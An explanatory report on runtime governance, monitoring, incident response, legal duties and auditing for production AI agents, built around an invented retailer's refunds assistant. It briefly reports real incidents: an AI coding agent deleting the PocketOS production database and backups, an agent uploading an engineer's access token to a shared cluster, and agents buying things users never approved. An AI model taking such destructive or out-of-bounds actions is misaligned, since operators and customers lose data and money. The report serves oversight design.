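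Some actions cannot be offset by a later one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the policy engine require explicit authorisation for these. It also warns that offsetting actions gets harder when several agents act at once. If the assistant refunds an order and a delivery agent cancels the parcel in response, reversing only the refund leaves the customer charged for goods that won't arrive.

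An overpaid refund is hard to undo because the retailer needs the customer's cooperation. Customers are no better off when their own agent makes the mistake. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". Google's payment protocol for agents records what each party saw, which helps in a dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this record doesn't help someone whose agent bought something they never approved.

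### Delays, staging and holds

The owner can often make an action reversible by delaying when it becomes final. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. In another post, Abdelwahab describes software that marks a volume for deletion and calculates when to delete it. The user sees the volume disappear but can still get it back. The delay must apply to every way of taking the action, and the agent must not have permission to shorten it.

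Staging holds all of a task's outside effects until they have all passed a check. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's local changes reversible and holds its emails or payments. The system releases them if the complete set passes; otherwise, it blocks them and rolls back the local changes. Staging suits tasks with steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, unless a step depends on an outside reply to an earlier one.

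For money, the equivalent is a hold. The retailer could tell the customer at once that it has approved a refund but release the payment 24 hours later. Meta's Muse makes each purchase with a single-use card number, SiliconANGLE reports. This prevents a thief who copies the number from continuing to spend with it, but it doesn't reverse a purchase the agent has already made.

Holding refunds makes honest customers wait, and those who need the money will mind. The retailer could hold only refunds that show a warning sign, or hold all refunds for a few days after it changes a rule.

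### The cost of finding out late

Suppose someone at the retailer edits the rule on missing parcels, and the assistant begins to pay claims it should refuse. It pays six wrong refunds an hour, averaging 25 euros, on top of its usual 30 refunds. The loss is:

loss = rate × (time to detection + time to stop) − amount recovered

The rate is 150 euros an hour. Suppose stopping the payments takes half an hour and the retailer gets back 20% of the money by asking customers to return it.

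| | Found after one hour | Found after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Time until payments stop | 1.5 hours | 168.5 hours |
| Wrong refunds | 9 | 1,011 |
| Value of wrong refunds | €225 | €25,275 |
| Recovered from customers | €45 | €5,055 |
| Net loss | €180 | €20,220 |
| Net loss if every refund waits 24 hours | €0 | €17,340 |

The 24-hour hold prevents the whole loss if someone notices within an hour, because no money has left yet. If nobody notices for a week, it prevents only 14% of the loss, because the retailer can cancel only the last day's payments. To prevent the whole loss, a hold must last longer than it takes to detect the problem and stop the agent.

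Recovering the money may also not cover the wages of the staff who do it. If each of the 1,011 customers takes ten minutes of staff time, the work takes about 168 hours and brings in 30 euros an hour. Many of those customers will believe the retailer owed them the money.

Staff can realistically find this fault within an hour, but only by reading individual refunds. The payment totals won't trigger an alert, because 36 refunds an hour is below the threshold of 50. About one in six refunds is now wrong, so a clerk who reads the first 20 after the change has a 97% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund. At five minutes per refund, this takes one clerk less than two hours, or two clerks about an hour.

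The calculation assumes a steady rate. If customers tell each other about the fault, the rate will climb until it reaches the spending caps. A deliberate attack taking 5,000 euros an hour would cost 2,500 euros in the half-hour needed to stop the payments. Stopping quickly matters more in an attack than with a faulty rule, which does most of its damage before anyone notices.

### Drills

The half-hour in that calculation is a guess until the retailer measures it. Staff can do this in a copy of the system with fake money. They queue some payments, have the assistant delegate a task, schedule a job for ten minutes later and then press stop. They record how long the stop takes and count the actions that still go through. If any do, some service isn't checking whether the assistant's permission is still valid.

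The retailer should also run a drill for its backups, restoring one to a separate system and comparing it with the payment records, which would reveal mismatches like the one at PocketOS. It should confirm that the assistant's credentials can't delete the backup. Once or twice a year, it should start a drill outside office hours, because there may be only one person who knows how to revoke a token, and that person may not be at work.

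Drills usually start when someone raises the alarm, so they don't test detection. In the week-long example, detection takes more than 99% of the time. It is better to plant a faulty rule in the test copy, give the monitoring staff the copy's records as part of their normal work, and measure how long they take to notice.

People tend to rehearse only the failures they have imagined. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't have been possible and that the company had "evals", or tests, for this. Those tests evidently didn't cover an old API command used with a token that someone had left in a file. It helps if someone outside the team chooses the scenario, preferably from another company's incident.

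### Sharing incidents

Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April 2026, another customer lost a production volume through the same API command and asked for help in the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway changed the command only after Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Support staff can treat such a report as a customer's mistake and close it. The retailer should send every report of a loss that the assistant or its tools made possible to the assistant's owner, including losses that staff reversed.

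Companies can also learn from each other, though participants in the NIST workshops described a lack of shared information about incidents. Anthropic has published examples from its internal log, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. Amazon reviews incidents internally even when customers didn't notice them, but it published its account of the Kiro event the day after the Financial Times story.

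Public incident databases rely heavily on press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, which covers the Meta case, qualifies most of the facts with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the loss of all backups and "significant data loss", but Railway recovered the data, so anyone counting losses from the summary would get this case wrong.

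These collections are useful for finding scenarios but poor for estimating risk. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many agents ran and for how long. Deleted databases are probably overrepresented because they make the news, while near misses and small overpayments that no customer reports rarely do.

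A voluntary report would be much more useful if it stated what the agent had permission to do, which check was missing or failed, when the harm began, when someone noticed, when it stopped and how much the company recovered. It should also give the number of similar actions that went well. A company can share this without naming customers, but its lawyers may object because the same facts could support a claim against it. The law requires reports of some serious incidents, but a retailer would probably not report 9 wrong refunds, or even 1,011.

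## Meeting legal duties and showing that the controls work

Whether a company must report an incident, keep logs or appoint someone to oversee an agent depends mostly on what the agent is for and where it operates. Few laws mention AI agents by name, but existing laws cover them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include agents, which are not a separate legal category. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

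For the invented retailer, which sells to customers in the EU, the binding rules are the AI Act, data-protection law, and ordinary contract and consumer law. Singapore's framework and most regulators' publications on agents are only advice. The main US document on monitoring binds only federal agencies.

### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Some are products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others have an intended purpose on a list that includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control.

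*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, not on how its developer built it. In the paper's classification, a customer-service agent that processes refunds must meet transparency duties and comply with data-protection law. It becomes high-risk if it contributes to decisions about credit or insurance.

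The refunds assistant is therefore not high-risk. But since 2 August 2026, its provider has had to design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. According to *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, and an agent that talks only to other machines doesn't need one.

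The retailer's use of AI could easily become high-risk. If the assistant starts offering customers monthly instalments after judging whether they can afford them, it is assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list. The list exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the fraud agent can stay as it is. Monitoring and evaluating workers is also on the list. If the retailer has a model read the traces and rank its clerks by accuracy, that model is probably high-risk, even though the assistant it helps to govern is not.

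General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on how the provider describes the system in instructions, marketing, contracts and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Read literally, this rule could cover many personal agents that browse, write and buy on a user's behalf. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

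A company also can't escape the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several agents. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidelines, systems with a combined purpose must be assessed as a whole.

### Duties and dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Papers written before July 2026 often give the old date of 2 August 2026. The postponement covers the chapter with the main requirements. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reports that it will also start on the new dates.

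| Duty for a high-risk system | Who carries it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider and deployer | The provider builds in automatic logs. The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Provider and deployer | The provider designs the system so that people can override and stop it. The deployer appoints people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
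| Monitoring in use | Deployer | The deployer follows the provider's instructions, watches how the system performs and suspends it if it may present a risk |
| Post-market monitoring | Provider | The provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan |
| Serious incidents | Deployer, then provider | The deployer informs the provider immediately, then the authorities. The provider normally reports within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a major disruption |

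A serious incident broadly means death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that wrongly refused credit to one ethnic group could therefore cause a reportable incident even if no single loss was large.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This leaves a gap when a company rents an agent from a vendor. A retailer that sees only the agent's final replies could comply and still be unable to investigate what the agent did. It should insist on a contract that gives it access to the agent's tool calls.

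Deployers also need a working way to stop the system, because they must suspend it if they have reason to think that even correct use may present a risk. They can't wait for the provider to finish a diagnosis. The Act expects providers to enable overseers to remain aware of their own tendency to trust automated output, but the experiments on approval suggest that awareness alone won't be enough.

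Providers will have little time to use the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans, which are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply.

The Omnibus also changed who supervises some agents. If the same company, or group of companies, develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the system and receives the incident reports. If the retailer built its own instalments agent on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the agent.

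High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the retailer launched its instalments agent in November 2027, it could run the agent for years outside the high-risk rules by avoiding significant design changes. This gives companies a reason to keep an old design even where a newer one would be safer.

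### When a change makes a new system

The Act is written for providers who define a purpose, assess the system for it and then sell a reasonably stable product. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines what happens when the system changes. A change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Anyone else who makes such a change becomes the provider, as does anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

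Applied to the retailer's agents, the rules might work like this:

| Invented change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The retailer adds instalment decisions to the bought-in refunds assistant | The purpose becomes high-risk, and the retailer becomes the provider |
| The vendor of a high-risk instalments agent replaces its model | Substantial if the change affects compliance and the first assessment didn't plan for it |
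| The agent learns from repayments, within limits the vendor documented beforehand | Not substantial |
| The retailer gives the agent a tool for raising existing credit limits | Probably substantial, because it adds a new function and new risks |
| Another vendor updates the fraud agent whose results the instalments agent uses | Unclear, because nobody has changed the instalments agent |

Schnurr illustrates the last problem with a hospital example. One system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's vendor updates its model to make it more accurate for elderly patients, within a plan it declared in advance. The update slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has altered it. The combination has changed without either system being substantially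 modified on its own.

Agents make the rules even harder to apply because an agent may take on a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an office assistant with access to email and personnel files might be asked to "sort out the applications for the warehouse job" and respond by ranking the candidates. That is a high-risk use, although neither its provider nor its deployer set it up for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

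Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is a legal argument, not a court's decision, but it follows quite naturally from the Act, since a provider can't show that a system still complies if it can't tell what has changed. They advise starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

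An agent's action space is a better baseline than its purpose. A provider's assessment could cover a fixed list of tools, permissions and rules, and a range of acceptable results on a fixed set of tests. Adding a tool would then be a visible change, and replacing a model would be acceptable if the results stayed within the range. In the office example, the assistant would have no access to job applications unless someone granted it, and that decision would be the time to ask about recruitment law. This approach wouldn't work for an agent that writes its own tools, and it relies on the tests covering the harms that matter.

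Providers may be tempted to define the first assessment so broadly that nothing later counts as unforeseen. Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice for providers. An authority should accept a planned change only if the provider has also stated how it will test the result and what result would make it withdraw the change. The paper proposes that the Commission publish criteria and examples of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance already does for software in medical devices. Its series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules, but regulators and smaller deployers need them too.

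If the retailer becomes a provider, it will need information from the company that built the original system. The Omnibus requires that company to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The retailer should therefore check for such a restriction before it adds the instalments tool, because it could otherwise take on all the provider's duties with no right to the information needed to meet them.

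### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's framework has no penalties and no supervisor. Organisations choose whether to follow it. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May. It has four parts:

1. Assess the risks and set limits before deployment, including which tasks suit an agent at all.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, with named responsibilities and approval at significant points.
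3. Apply technical controls during design, testing and operation.
4. Enable users to act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and training them to work with it.

The fourth part has no close equivalent in the AI Act's duties on logging and oversight. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the May version added a warning that when agents take over entry-level work, staff may lose basic skills and be unable to do the job by hand if the agent fails. At the retailer, a clerk who has only ever reviewed the assistant's drafts may not know how to process a refund without one. The May version also separates the responsibilities of companies that supply agent platforms from those of companies that build applications on them.

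Version 1.5 also added case studies from companies and government agencies, such as the three tiers at Dayos and the division of responsibility at PwC. Someone designing a process will find these more useful than general principles. But the organisations contributed the accounts themselves and had little reason to submit a failure, so the case studies are less useful as evidence that the processes work.

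Voluntary guidance can change quickly. IMDA revised its framework after four months, while the EU took almost eight months to turn the Omnibus from a proposal into law. That speed is an advantage when products change every few weeks, but nobody checks whether companies that say they follow the framework actually do. A customer can fix this by making particular practices binding in its contract with a supplier.

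### Guidance in the United States, Britain and France

US federal agencies have a firmer duty to monitor. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the impact of these systems, test them before use and monitor them afterwards, train their operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. Monitoring should detect changes in the system and in how people use it. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they were to stop using any high-impact system that fell short, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

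Stopping by default is a strong rule because an agency would otherwise face no consequence for a late assessment. The waivers could weaken the rule, and the memo can't supply the baselines and methods that participants in NIST's workshops said they lacked. The memo doesn't bind private companies, but a vendor that sells an agent to the government will probably have to supply much of the evidence.

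Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It presents early views, not formal guidance. Its main message is that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It warns against giving an agent a purpose so broad that almost any use of data would fit, or access to information that might be useful but isn't needed. For the refunds assistant, "help customers" would be too broad, but an engineer could use "decide refund claims on orders from the past year" to work out which records to exclude.

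In July 2024, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, advised organisations using generative AI to start from a specific need, list permitted and forbidden uses, choose a secure way to run the system and train its users. The CNIL wrote this advice mainly for systems that produce content, so it offers little on tool calls or delegation, but organisations can easily turn a list of forbidden uses into rules for a policy engine.

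EU data-protection law also limits decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a 20-euro refund probably doesn't reach that level, but refusing credit does. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't assume that it avoids these limits just because a clerk gives the final approval. If clerks approve nearly everything the instalments agent recommends, a court may conclude that the agent made the decision, and the approval tests would become legal evidence.

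Financial regulators have tended to build on their existing rules. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Banks and insurers would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Rating reliance is sensible because a firm that has dismissed its clerks depends on its agent more than one that still has them, even if the two agents are identical. The EU AI Act avoids some duplication by treating banks that comply with financial rules on internal governance as having met its monitoring duty.

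### Who answers for an agent's act

An AI agent can't own property or be sued, so someone else has to answer for what it does. The AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers, but it doesn't determine who compensates a customer. That depends mainly on contract law, negligence and product liability.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If the assistant accepts an offer from a customer's agent, the retailer generally can't get out of the deal by arguing that no employee saw it.

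*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision on a company's chatbot, reached a similar result. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but it is hard to see why a court would let a company profit from its software's answers without being responsible for the mistakes.

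In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades made by software. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs exchanged currency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program would always respond to the same inputs in the same way.

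That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, whose programmer may not have known that it would make a particular offer. A court might instead ask what the deployer knew about the agent's failures and whether it kept the agent running. If so, a retailer that had logged 40 similar errors and done nothing would be in a worse position than one facing its first. This gives companies a reason to act on monitoring results, but it could also tempt them not to monitor.

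Providers are more exposed to liability when someone is injured or property is damaged. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund went to a stranger couldn't use it to claim compensation. In 2024, a US federal court in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim against the software company Workday proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, but it shows that a vendor can't always leave liability to its customers.

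Users' legal position is the least certain. Someone who authorises a personal agent to shop will usually be bound by its purchases. The 1999 Act lets a person cancel some transactions if they made an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to correct it. The Act was written for people who order 100 items when they mean 10, and it is unclear whether it covers an error by the buyer's own agent. Sellers can prevent many such disputes by confirming unusual orders with the user.

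In practice, companies settle much of this in their contracts with each other. The retailer's agreement with its provider should state who pays if an unannounced model update causes losses, and the limit on the provider's liability should be related to the agent's spending caps. If the agent can lose 25,000 euros in a day, a liability limit equal to one month's subscription leaves the retailer with almost all the risk.

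### What an auditor should ask for

A company can have every document the law requires and still have controls that don't work. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It calls instead for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the events that trigger intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, which is the only item here that shows whether oversight works.

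| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A register with an owner for each agent | The auditor picks agents from invoices and sign-on logs, and finds them all in the register |
| Autonomy decisions | A signed decision with a threshold | The threshold is older than the results, and the live permissions match the decision |
| Traces | A logging policy and some example traces | Payments that the auditor picks from bank records all lead to complete traces |
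| Blocked actions | A list of rules and a count of blocks | Forbidden test actions fail, and similar permitted ones succeed |
| Human approval | Training certificates and an approval log | Clerks catch a known share of planted cases |
| Incident response | A written plan | A timed drill, with a count of actions that went through after the stop |

The auditor should choose the samples, because the retailer will tend to select complete traces. Even a random sample of traces can't reveal an action that left no trace, so the auditor should start from the payments in the bank's records and look for the matching traces. Starting from the traces instead tests whether the payments they record happened.

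Suppose an auditor picks 60 of the refunds assistant's payments and finds complete traces for 57. The other three were all made one afternoon when the logging server was down and the assistant kept paying. Traces are missing for 5% of the sample, and the share across all payments could plausibly be about 1% to 14%. The retailer states in its policy that it logs every payment, and its staff believed this. The remedy is to have the payment service refuse any payment whose trace it can't save.

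The same sample would reveal very little about harm. If one action in 500 is harmful, the sample has only an 11% chance of including any harmful actions. To judge the assistant's safety, the auditor needs the retailer's longer monitoring history, data on how often its reviewers miss harmful actions, and the final count of payments the retailer later reversed.

Counts of blocked actions are also ambiguous. If the policy engine blocked nothing last month, the assistant may have attempted nothing forbidden, or someone may have disconnected the engine. The auditor can find out which by attempting a forbidden refund from a test account. The auditor can also rerun a sample of the engine's old decisions, using the recorded facts and the rules in force at the time, and check that every result matches the original.

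IAPP notes that many companies have a log retention policy but can't show that it covers the system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can test this by asking for the trace of one refund from five months ago and timing how long it takes to arrive.

The auditor should check the dates behind each autonomy decision. If the retailer's records show that the assistant met a threshold of 0.4% wrong refunds, but someone set that threshold a day after the results came in, the records prove little. The auditor should also look for decisions to refuse or lower an agent's autonomy. An organisation that has made no such decision in 12 reviews may have excellent agents, but it should be able to explain why it never refused or lowered autonomy.

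### What developers disclose, and the complaint about paperwork

People outside a company usually can't run any of these tests. The latest AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclosed. It found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. It rated 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of these had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

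Some developers that publish no test results probably test carefully and share the results only with large customers. Tests of the underlying model may cover part of the risk, though they can't show what happens once a developer adds tools and permissions. But a retailer comparing two agents can't tell a careful developer from a careless one if neither publishes anything, and the careful one gains no advantage from its testing.

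The case against legal duties is that they will fill this gap with documents without making systems safer. Nannini and colleagues list eight other sets of EU rules that an agent's provider may have to consider alongside the AI Act, and propose a 12-step compliance process. A small company could spend its whole safety budget on lawyers. EU legislators concede in the Omnibus that the burden has been heavier than expected, but they attribute this to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations, not to the duties themselves. They responded by delaying the rules, simplifying forms for smaller companies and requiring fewer details to register systems that providers have classified as exempt.

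The reply is that outsiders have no other way to see how a system behaves overall. A customer sees one conversation and a clerk sees one draft, so neither can tell whether an instalments agent refuses one group more often than another. Finding that out takes records of thousands of decisions and the power to demand them. An authority can test the claims in even an imperfect document, and a company that has made a false statement in it can face a fine.

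Both sides are right about different kinds of evidence. A 60-page description of a company's commitment to oversight takes a great deal of work and would look the same whether or not the company's clerks were paying attention. A planted-case result takes a few hours a week to produce and is worth reading because it could show that the clerks are missing cases they should catch. Regulators could reduce the burden and learn more by accepting shorter descriptions and requiring more test results. The Commission could start with its forthcoming template for monitoring plans, using it to ask providers for the miss rate of each important check, the number of cases behind that rate, and the time the last drill took to stop the system.

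Companies might respond by choosing easy tests, just as they can already choose easy examples to publish. An authority would therefore need to supply some of the planted cases itself and keep them secret until the test. That takes skilled staff. An authority without them will tend to ask for documents instead, because it can check that a document exists without knowing how the agent works.
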